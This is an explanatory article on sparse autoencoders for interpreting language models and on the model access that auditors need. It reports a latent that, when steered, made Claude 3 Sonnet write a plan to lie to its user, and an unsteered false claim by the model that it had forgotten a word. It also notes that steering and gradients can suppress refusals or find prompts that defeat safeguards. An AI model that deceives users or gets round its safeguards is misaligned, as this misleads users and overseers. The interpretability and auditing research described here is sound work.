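# Sparse autoencoders for reading the internal states of language models: what they recover, what access they need and what limits their scale

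## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it reads

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation, a vector of several thousand unlabelled numbers, as a short list of active units. People can often name what a unit responds to, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or mistakes in computer code. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network's internal workings produce its outputs. The technique spread from 2023. It rests on two hypotheses about how networks store information. One is almost certainly false in its strongest form, and the best demonstrations of the other come from very small networks.

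### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Both parts read from a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and add their results back to it. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a probability for every possible next token.

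Llama-3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Anyone who pauses the computation after layer 16 can copy 4,096 numbers for each token. That vector is called an activation, and the place where it was read is called the site. Reading after every layer gives 131,072 numbers per token.

Such numbers are often hard to interpret one at a time. In an MLP, each hidden unit, or neuron, has its own activation. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and mentions one in a vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, though they still dispute how hard neurons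 are to interpret. There is even less reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to be interpretable, because nothing in the architecture singles them out. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could apply an arbitrary invertible transformation to such vectors and undo it in the weights that follow, which would change the numbers in every coordinate but leave the model otherwise the same.

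### Features as directions

Directions in activation space may be a better unit than single coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a feature, meaning a concept or property such as "this text is in French", as a direction in that space. Under this hypothesis, an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to expect linear representation. Because layers consist mostly of multiplications and additions, a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored as a direction in one step, but not one stored nonlinearly.

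Evidence that a model represents something linearly depends on testing for the right feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers trained to read from its activations whether a piece was black or white scored between 62 and 75%. Classifiers trained to read whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent scored 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but relative to the player about to move rather than by colour.

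Lee and colleagues separate a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and Llama-3 8B, a close relative of the model above, represents the numbers it uses in two-digit addition on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form almost certainly false for transformers, but accepts that directions approximate some features well. The weak form is safe but uninformative, since success with one feature in one model does not imply success with other features or models. An SAE whose dictionary contains only single directions can therefore describe the circle of weekdays only in pieces, and somebody has to notice that the pieces belong together.

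### Superposition

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to each other, and a language model plausibly represents far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the model stores the extra concepts in directions that overlap slightly. High-dimensional spaces have room for many such directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, which puts them within about a degree of a right angle, and the number of directions that can fit while keeping every overlap below a small fixed limit grows exponentially with the dimension.

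Some popular figures overstate how many nearly perpendicular vectors fit in a space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the illustration that 100 dimensions can hold 100,000 vectors at angles of 88 to 92 degrees to one another. The Welch bound, a standard limit on how far apart vectors can be, rules this out. Among that many vectors, at least one pair must have a cosine of about 0.1 or more in size, which puts their angle nearly six degrees or more from a right angle.

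When one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it appears slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues found that tiny networks store more features, despite this interference, when each feature is active less often. They trained the networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all features were always present, the networks kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

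It is harder to establish whether large models do the same, because polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that if two features are each aligned with one of two neurons, rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features' directions remain perpendicular and do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues found that networks prevented from using superposition still developed polysemantic neurons, because a language model's training objective can favor representing two features ambiguously over representing one cleanly. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) provides more direct evidence, reporting that real language models show strong superposition and quantitatively match a toy model. Shi and colleagues caution that such fits concern the final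 matrix, which converts vectors into token predictions, so they do not establish what happens in the intermediate layers.

### Three directions in a plane

The smallest useful case has three features and two dimensions. Shi and colleagues use it as a worked example. Place three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A sparse autoencoder reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, then applying a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

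| Features present | Activation | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| second, at strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 |
| first and second, at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three, at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, its reading is exact at any strength, because the overlap only produces negative readings for the other two features and the ReLU sets those to zero. When two are present at strength 1, each cancels half of the other, so both read 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present at equal strength, the activation is zero, the same as for an input with no features, so no method can tell the two cases apart. Different readout weights can correct the readings for one of the three pairs, but not for all three at once.

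The arrangement therefore works only if features seldom occur together. Suppose each is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others. When the first feature appears, there is about a 2% chance that another is also present, and the other 98% of readings are exact. If each were present on half of all tokens, three-quarters of the readings would be wrong. The ReLU matters as much as the rarity. Shi and colleagues show that when two features share a single dimension in opposite directions, a linear readout never captures more than half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a ReLU readout approaches all of it as they become rarer.

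### The autoencoder

In the toy case the directions are given. In Llama-3.1 8B nobody knows them, or how many there are, and the SAE has to learn them from activations alone. It consists of two steps. The encoder computes

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

and the decoder computes

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation, which has 4,096 numbers in the Llama case. The units of the SAE's hidden layer are called latents, and the list f(x) has one entry for each. This list is longer than x. For example, a dictionary eight times as wide as the residual stream has 32,768 latents. W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. Each column of W_dec is the direction for one latent, and the columns together form the dictionary. The output x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of dictionary directions, the same form that an activation has under the linear hypothesis.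 A negative offset in b_enc, which the toy example did not need, cuts off the small positive overlaps that are unavoidable when thousands of directions share a space.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make x̂ close to x while few latents are active. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to a commercial model, the quantity to minimise, averaged over activations, is

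‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i and λ sets the price of activity. Without the second term the task would be trivial, since a hidden layer wider than its input can copy it perfectly without finding anything of interest. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ closes a loophole: training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every direction to match. Later designs enforce sparsity by other rules.

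Bricken and colleagues used a simple encoder, one matrix and one ReLU, for a problem whose exact solution is NP-hard. They chose it partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot read. The SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should extract roughly what the model's own next layer can. The encoder also scales to billions of activations.

The SAE receives only vectors, never the text, and nothing in its training refers to meaning. A person or another language model names a latent afterwards by looking at the passages on which it fires. Many papers call latents "features", which assumes that a given latent matches something the model represents.

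### From image patches to language models

The idea behind sparse autoencoders is older than language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field looked for a set of elements that could reconstruct any small patch of a nature photograph using only a few at a time. They minimised the same kind of sum, reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many elements. From 16 × 16 pixel patches, their algorithm learned 192 elements. Most were short oriented edges at various positions and scales, and they closely resemble the patterns that cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to. Principal components analysis, the standard tool for such data, does not produce these edges. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) treated the case with more elements than input dimensions, as superposition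 requires.

Two groups brought the method to language models at almost the same time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict where the latent would fire. Latents scored higher on this test than individual coordinates, random directions and principal components, but the advantage shrank with depth and almost vanished in the last layer. One latent fired on certain apostrophes, and removing it from the residual stream mainly lowered the probability the model gave to a following "s". Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents in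 detail.

All three models were tiny, and it was unclear whether the method would work at a useful scale. In 2024, Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4, while other groups trained SAEs on the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

### What Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet

Claude 3 Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model in the spring of 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents in each SAE were active on a given token.

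The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other landmarks and similar bridges. When the researchers fed the model the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this latent had the highest average activation each time. It also fires on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. To test whether the latent's direction influences the output, the researchers steered the model by holding the latent at ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

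A latent for addition in computer code is harder to explain as a detector of particular words. It fires on the name of a function that adds two numbers, but not when a function with the same name multiplies them. If a function `bar` only calls another function, `foo`, the latent fires on `bar` when `foo` adds but not when `foo` multiplies. When the researchers forced the latent on while the model worked out a program that multiplies 1 by 2, the model output 3 and an explanation that the function returns a sum. Another latent fires on division by zero and on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same typo in an English sentence.

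To check whether individual neurons would have revealed the same concepts, Templeton and colleagues took a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary and computed each one's correlation with every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. The latents named above are hand-picked, but the researchers also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. They used a language model to write and test a description of each, and the latents scored clearly higher on average. The researchers had more trouble determining how reliably a latent fires when its supposed concept is present.

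### Latents for deception

Some of the millions of latents represent secrecy, manipulation, biding one's time and what AI researchers call a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. These latents respond to a subject, so their activation is not by itself a sign that the model is deceiving anyone. A model trained on novels and news has to represent deception in order to follow a plot. The passages that most strongly activate the treacherous-turn latent include complaints about websites that bring in advertisements once they dominate their market. Templeton and colleagues warn against confusing knowledge of lies, the ability to lie and actual lying. When they asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself, one of the latents that activated represents AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They note that the model might use that concept simply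 to explain that its training made it harmless.

A latent's activity also doesn't show that the model uses it to produce an answer. Templeton and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off active latents one by one. The latent for California was among the five with the largest effect on the answer "Sacramento", but it ranked only 97th by activity. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effect. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest is that the activation carries some information about the feature, and the highest is an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. Observing that a latent is active supports a claim at the bottom of this scale, and stronger claims require an intervention.

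Interventions also need careful interpretation. When researchers held the secrecy latent at five times its highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote out a plan to lie to the user. This shows what the latent can cause at a strength that never occurs in normal use. A more informative case began with a falsehood that the model produced without steering. When asked to forget a word, it replied that it had, which a transformer cannot do while the word is still in its input. Among the latents active just before the reply, the researchers noticed one for inner conflict and dilemmas, which someone searching the dictionary for "deception" would not have thought to check. When they raised it to twice its maximum, the model gave the word and admitted that it could not forget it.

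## What access to the model is needed, and who has it

The researchers who found the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude worked for the company that owned the model, so they could record an activation, overwrite it and let the computation continue. Most people who use Claude can only send text and get text back, which is not enough to run an SAE on it. Looking up which latents fire on a sentence requires far less access to the model than training a dictionary does.

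### What each operation requires

Reading an SAE's latents requires the activation at the site where the SAE was trained. For a dictionary trained on Llama-3.1 8B after layer 16, that means the 4,096 numbers per token at that site, because training fitted the encoder to those coordinates. Any rescaling used in training must also be applied. Templeton and colleagues scaled Claude 3 Sonnet's activations so that their average squared length equalled the width of the residual stream, and raw vectors fed to their encoder would activate the wrong latents. Only part of the model has to run. In the Llama example, layers 17 to 32 can be skipped because they play no part in producing the activation after layer 16.

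Training an SAE requires the same vectors in large numbers. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations for a one-layer model. At 16 bits per number, one Llama activation takes 8,192 bytes, so 8 billion of them from one site would take about 66 terabytes. The text used to produce them would take only about 30 gigabytes. Whoever trains the SAE also needs some control over that text, because the SAE cannot learn a concept that is absent from it.

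Steering and ablation (switching a latent off) need write access to the forward pass, the computation that leads from the input to the prediction. To hold latent i at strength c, the researcher replaces the activation x with

x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

where fᵢ(x) is the latent's current strength and dᵢ its direction. Ablation is the case c = 0. Everything else in the activation stays as it was, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The remaining layers then run on the changed vector. When the model is writing text, the change usually has to be repeated for every new token.

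Ablation takes one extra run per latent, which adds up. With 300 active latents on each of 20 tokens, a full test of one prompt needs 6,000 runs. Gradients offer a shortcut called attribution. The researcher picks an output score, such as the model's score for "Sacramento", and computes its gradient g at the site: 4,096 numbers that give the change in the score for a small change in each coordinate. Switching off latent i should then change the score by roughly

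−fᵢ(x) (dᵢ · g)

One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to estimate all 6,000 effects. The estimate assumes that the later layers respond linearly, so researchers often confirm the largest effects by running the ablations.

End-to-end fine-tuning is the most demanding operation. It adjusts an SAE so that the model still predicts well when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE's output goes into the forward pass, the model computes its prediction error, and the gradient of that error is backpropagated through layers 17 to 32 into the SAE. This requires write access and gradients at every training step. The language model's weights stay fixed, so whoever holds them only has to send back the gradient at the site, another 4,096 numbers per token.

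### Why text and token probabilities are not enough

Computing an activation from the input text requires the model's weights, so anyone who has Llama's weights and a prompt can recompute the activation after layer 16. The reply alone contains very little information about that activation. Each token Llama-3.1 outputs is one of 128,256 possible tokens, so it carries at most 17 bits of information, while the activation occupies 65,536 bits. Running a closed model's text through an open model yields the open model's activations, which may reveal something about the text but not how the closed model processed it.

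Probabilities provide more information, and they are nearly sufficient at one site, the final activation. In its last step, Llama multiplies the rescaled final activation by a matrix with 128,256 rows and 4,096 columns to give every token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Someone with that matrix and the exact probability of every token could solve for the rescaled activation, because there are far more equations than unknowns. Without the matrix, they could still use many complete probability lists to recover these final activations up to an unknown linear transformation. In principle, that is enough to train a new dictionary for this site, but not to use one that someone else trained there.

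In practice, this route is not useful. Commercial services usually return the probabilities of only a few top tokens, or none. The last layer is also a poor place to use latents, because their advantage over simpler directions almost vanished there in the small models that Cunningham and colleagues studied. Activations from the middle of the network can't be recovered from the output either, because many nonlinear layers lie in between and nobody can undo those layers without knowing their weights.

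### Holding the weights and being served activations

None of these operations requires a copy of the weights. Each can run on a machine that someone else controls, if the owner passes the required values in and out. But someone who has downloaded Llama-3.1 8B, about 16 gigabytes, can read any site on any text and repeat the experiment on exactly the same model in five years. Researchers who receive activations from a provider are limited to the sites, volume and model version it offers, for as long as it offers them. If the provider updates the model, an existing dictionary may no longer fit.

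An outsider also has no simple way to check that the activations come from the model the public uses. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, say that one advantage of auditing by queries alone is that the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. An auditor who receives activations can compare the hosted model's answers with the public product's, but matching answers do not prove that the activations are genuine.

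Training a sparse autoencoder takes billions of activations, and about 2 million activations from one site of Llama-3.1 8B take up as many bytes as the entire model. A provider that caps outgoing data tightly enough to stop anyone from copying the weights will therefore also stop outsiders from exporting enough activations for training, so training has to happen where the model runs. The trained autoencoder is small by comparison. With 32,768 latents, it has about 268 million weights and fits in roughly half a gigabyte. The provider also sends less data for each token if it runs the encoder itself and sends only the results. If 100 latents fire on a token, their index numbers and strengths take about 400 bytes, a twentieth of the raw activation.

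Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. Llama 3.3 70B needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, several times what a consumer graphics card holds, and models with a trillion parameters need clusters of specialised machines.

### Levels of access in the auditing literature

People who write about AI audits usually describe levels of access starting from a scheme that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can choose inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the freedom to fine-tune it.

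Casper and colleagues added two terms. Outside-the-box access covers information about how a developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code and the results of internal tests. De facto white-box access lets an auditor run any process on the model indirectly, but not copy its parameters. De facto white-box access fits SAE work best, because it permits every operation described above, and none of them requires copying the parameters.

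| Operation | What the model's holder must allow | Lowest level that can suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Reading latents | activations out, at one site | grey-box, if it includes that site |
| Training an SAE | billions of activations, or training beside the model | grey-box with a very large quota |
| Steering and ablation | changed activations in | de facto white-box |
| Attribution | gradients out | de facto white-box |
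| End-to-end fine-tuning | reconstructions in and gradients out, at every step | de facto white-box |

The first two rows allow more than Casper and colleagues do in their summary of techniques, where they rule out mechanistic interpretability under grey-box access. Their typical example of that access is token probabilities, and an auditor who has only those cannot run an SAE. But by their definition, grey-box access can also include activations, and an auditor who gets these at the right site can run one.

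Later papers have not produced an agreed definition of grey-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the levels as cumulative, so that white-box access includes everything in grey-box access, which includes everything in black-box access. It treats outside-the-box access as separate. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, a grey-box investigator has the logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but none of the model's internals. The typical example is a business that deploys another company's model. Grey-box access in this sense is useless for an SAE. A contract that promises an auditor "grey-box access" would therefore need to specify the sites in the model, the model version, the number of tokens, and whether the auditor may change activations as well as read them.

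Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries alone fall short. There are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. Auditors also cannot separate the model from the filters that a company places around it, so a refusal may come from either. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because it carries fewer risks than deeper access and works on any kind of system. They leave open when an audit needs more, so their position is largely compatible with that of Casper and colleagues. The case for access to internals has so far rested largely on what that access makes possible, but it also has some experimental support. In an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, the one team limited to queries failed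 to find an objective that colleagues had planted in the model.

### Who has access now

A developer has full access to its own models, which is why the SAE work on Claude 3 Sonnet came from Anthropic and the work on GPT-4 came from OpenAI. Outsiders can read only what these companies publish, which is not enough to repeat the work. Templeton and colleagues did not report the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, left the units off certain plots and showed text through a simplified tokenizer, citing safety and competitive reasons. They published the number of latents in each dictionary but not the model's width, so readers can't work out how many times wider than the residual stream the dictionaries were. Because the compute plots lack units, outsiders also can't tell how much compute a similar dictionary would need. Readers can browse passages on which a latent fired, but they can't test it on their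 own sentences.

Anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model has the same access to its weights and activations as its developer, but many companies that release weights do not release the training data. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) names Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as models whose developers have opened at least part of the system, but says competing companies have become more restrictive about data and architecture. Academic work on SAEs has focused on open-weight models. At least two groups, OpenMOSS at Fudan University and EleutherAI, have released ready-made dictionaries for Llama-3.1 8B, so a newcomer can start reading latents without training anything.

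Outside evaluators of closed models depend on agreements with developers for access. Casper and colleagues reported in January 2024 that publicly known voluntary external audits had involved black-box access and limited documentation. Two years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* still described third-party access as dependent on the developer's discretion and often limited to queries, with access to internals "currently highly limited". A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, says that METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three small organisations that test frontier models, "survive on whatever access they can negotiate". These agreements are seldom published in full, so some evaluators may well have had more access than the public record shows.

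### Hosted models and feature services

Some services run the model for the user and expose part of its internal state, which gives more access than a chat window but less than a download. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research project led from Northeastern University, keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared machines, which researchers use through a Python library called nnsight. The user writes a short program as if the model were on a local computer. For example, the program might run a prompt, take the residual stream after layer 16, subtract a direction from it, continue the forward pass and save the output. The library records these steps and sends them to the server, which carries them out during the forward pass and returns only the values the user asked to save. This avoids sending terabytes of activations to the user's computer.

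NDIF runs models with public weights for researchers who lack the hardware to run them. A company could use the same design to give auditors de facto white-box access to a closed model, but it would have to limit what programs may return more strictly than NDIF does, because a program that can save any value can also save the weights, a piece at a time.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, sold narrower access. In 2024 it trained an SAE on an intermediate layer of Llama 3.3 70B and offered the latents through an API, so users never had to handle activation vectors. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes how users could browse a map of named latents, use them as classifiers, or set one to a chosen value and see how the answers changed. In the company's demonstration, the model described the Andromeda Galaxy while Goodfire turned up a latent for pirate speech. The style changed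 fully at a strength of about 0.5, and by 1 many of the facts were wrong, with distances and speeds converted into nautical units.

Users of such a service see only the latents its owner leaves in. Goodfire removed latents that it judged harmful, mostly ones related to graphic descriptions of crime. These and dead latents, which never fire, made up about 3.5% of the Llama 3.3 70B dictionary and about 30% of an earlier one for Llama 3.1 8B. Removing harmful latents is reasonable for a commercial product, but an auditor looking for dangerous behaviour would want to see them. Goodfire let safety researchers apply for the unfiltered version. By February 2026, it had deprecated the API and the demonstration.

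The dictionary is still available, though the service has ended. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that hosts SAEs made by many groups, lists it alongside dictionaries for Gemma, Qwen, Olmo and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Visitors can search more than 50 million latents and other vectors, enter a sentence to see which latents activate, and steer some of the models, either in a browser or through an API. This is the easiest way to try an SAE before buying hardware. Neuronpedia has no Claude or Gemini models.

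### What laws, agreements and bills provide

Governments have begun to require or encourage outside testing, but this does not necessarily give testers a right to see a model's activations. In the European Union, developers can voluntarily follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies to models that pose systemic risk. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an appendix requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test such models, unless they can show that the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. This requirement does not by itself settle how much access evaluators get, which was contentious. A draft of the Code expected developers to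 give evaluators largely unrestricted access on request, along with time, engineering help and computing budgets. Industry lobbyists said this went far beyond existing practice.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", wording that seems broad enough to cover activations. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the rules, including by demanding access. Independent researchers gain access through these powers only if the Commission brings them in.

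American arrangements for access have so far been voluntary. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with several developers for access to their models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that, under a later executive order, the developer of a model with advanced cyber capabilities may give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release, subject to protections for security and intellectual property. In December, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. That pledge is also voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that it sets no deadline for the auditors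 to finish. An auditor hired under it could do the whole audit by sending prompts, without examining the model's internal states.

Congress is considering three firmer proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three bills would set up an evaluation regime under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would instead rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act's approach suits SAE work best, because on-site evaluators could use a model's activations without taking any data away. But on-site testing can also consist only of asking the model questions. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text when they released their outline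 (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and Hashim and colleagues note that most of the measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

### Theft, secrecy and misuse

Developers have serious reasons to restrict outside access to their models' internals. The most obvious is the risk of theft, since anyone who copies the weights has the whole product and can train away its safeguards. Legislators share this concern. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, alongside loss of control over the model.

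The usual reply is that auditors can study a model without being able to take it away. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that permit analysis but not copying, secure research rooms, and legal duties like those of auditors in other industries. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argue for evaluations that go deeper than black-box testing, and examine technical safeguards for running them remotely. There are signs that governments accept similar restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that models under review in Washington would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and that even the developer's employees would have limited use of the models.

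This reply is strong but incomplete for SAEs. Activations from a single site reveal far less than a copy of the weights would. Activations from just before and just after a layer reveal more, since someone with enough of them could train a network to imitate that layer. A provider can reduce the risk by limiting how many tokens and sites an outsider may read, and by running SAE training on its own machines. These limits would hinder a researcher who wants to build a better dictionary, but they hardly affect an auditor who wants to check a few thousand conversations.

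Secrecy is harder to protect, because the number of entries in even one raw activation vector reveals the width of the residual stream. If the provider also labels the sites by layer, an outsider can estimate the model's size. As a rule of thumb, the number of parameters in a conventional transformer is about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. This gives 6.4 billion for Llama-3.1 8B, which is roughly right, and the same calculation for Claude 3 Sonnet would have revealed its approximate size, which Anthropic left out of its paper. A confidentiality agreement can deal with this. So can a service that returns latents instead of activations, but then the auditor has to rely on a dictionary that the audited company trained and perhaps filtered. Some developers have disputed that auditors need to look inside the model at all. Google claimed in 2021, while lobbying on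 the AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues cite this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

The risk of misuse depends on which operations the access allows. Reading latents is fairly harmless, but write access and gradients are as useful to an attacker as to an auditor. Steering might suppress a model's tendency to refuse, and gradients help to find prompts that defeat its safeguards. Casper and colleagues rightly list the greater power of such attacks among the benefits of white-box audits, but it also explains why companies hesitate to grant access. Goodfire argued that releasing SAEs for the leading open models of 2024 did not meaningfully add to risks such as biological weapons, because the models themselves did not seem capable enough. That argument weakens as models improve, although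 anyone who has a model's weights can already remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, with or without an SAE. With closed models, a developer that gives outsiders access to the forward pass gives them an ability they did not have before.

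## Collecting and storing activations

Someone who has the weights of Llama-3.1 8B still has to turn text into the vectors that an SAE learns from. In most projects, researchers choose a body of text, run the model over it and copy out the vector at each chosen site. They discard the vectors from a few unusual tokens, shuffle and rescale the rest, and either write them to disk or feed them straight into training. Each step is simple, but the volume of data is a problem because activations from even one site take up about 2,000 times as much space as the text.

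### Choosing the text

Developers train most large SAEs on the kind of text they use to pretrain language models: web pages, books and code. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this for more than 400 SAEs on Google's open Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope* (2024). For GPT-4o, OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents, then applied it to chat conversations with later versions of the model, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Storing the activations from one site in Llama for that many tokens would take 1.1 petabytes.

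Pretraining text covers many subjects, but it contains little of what a chat model does, such as answering instructions and refusing some of them. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes a direct test of how much this matters, using the small chat model Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. The researchers trained two SAEs at the same site with identical settings and 32,768 latents each, one on 400 million tokens of the Pile, a collection of mostly web text, and the other on 400 million tokens of chat transcripts.

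| Training text | Explained variance on chat | Explained variance on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat transcripts | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

Each SAE loses about six points on the other's text. The loss was much more serious for refusal, a concept that matters to safety. The researchers computed a "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's activations at the end of harmful requests and at the end of harmless ones. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate this direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did. The closest latent in the Pile SAE fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared, so it seemed to represent harm as a subject. The researchers suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for a dictionary of this size to learn a latent for them. They also trained SAEs on the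 base model, before its chat training, and found that the choice of text affected the refusal direction more than the choice of model. They trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text, on a tiny model, so the exact figures may not apply to other models.

Another gap, in language, appeared when Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on different parts of the Pile. The worst results came from Europarl, which contains European Parliament proceedings in many languages. The researchers attribute this to the SAEs' training text being mostly English.

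One compromise is to train on pretraining text first and on conversations afterwards. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Gemma Scope 2* for the chat versions of the Gemma 3 models. They took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had each Gemma model write its own responses. The original LMSYS responses came from many models, so using them would have meant studying how Gemma processes other models' text. Both collections date from 2023 and probably include little of the tool use and long autonomous work that auditors now want to examine.

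For reasoning models, the text also needs to include the model's reasoning. DeepSeek R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In 2025 Goodfire trained two SAEs on R1's activations, one using Goodfire's own reasoning dataset and the other using OpenR1-Math, a large set of mathematical reasoning. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes latents for behaviour typical of such models, such as backtracking from a failed attempt. It also mentions that the set of active latents shifts strongly between the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer, so transcripts that contain only questions and answers would leave out a stage in which the model's activations look quite different.

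### Capturing, shuffling and rescaling

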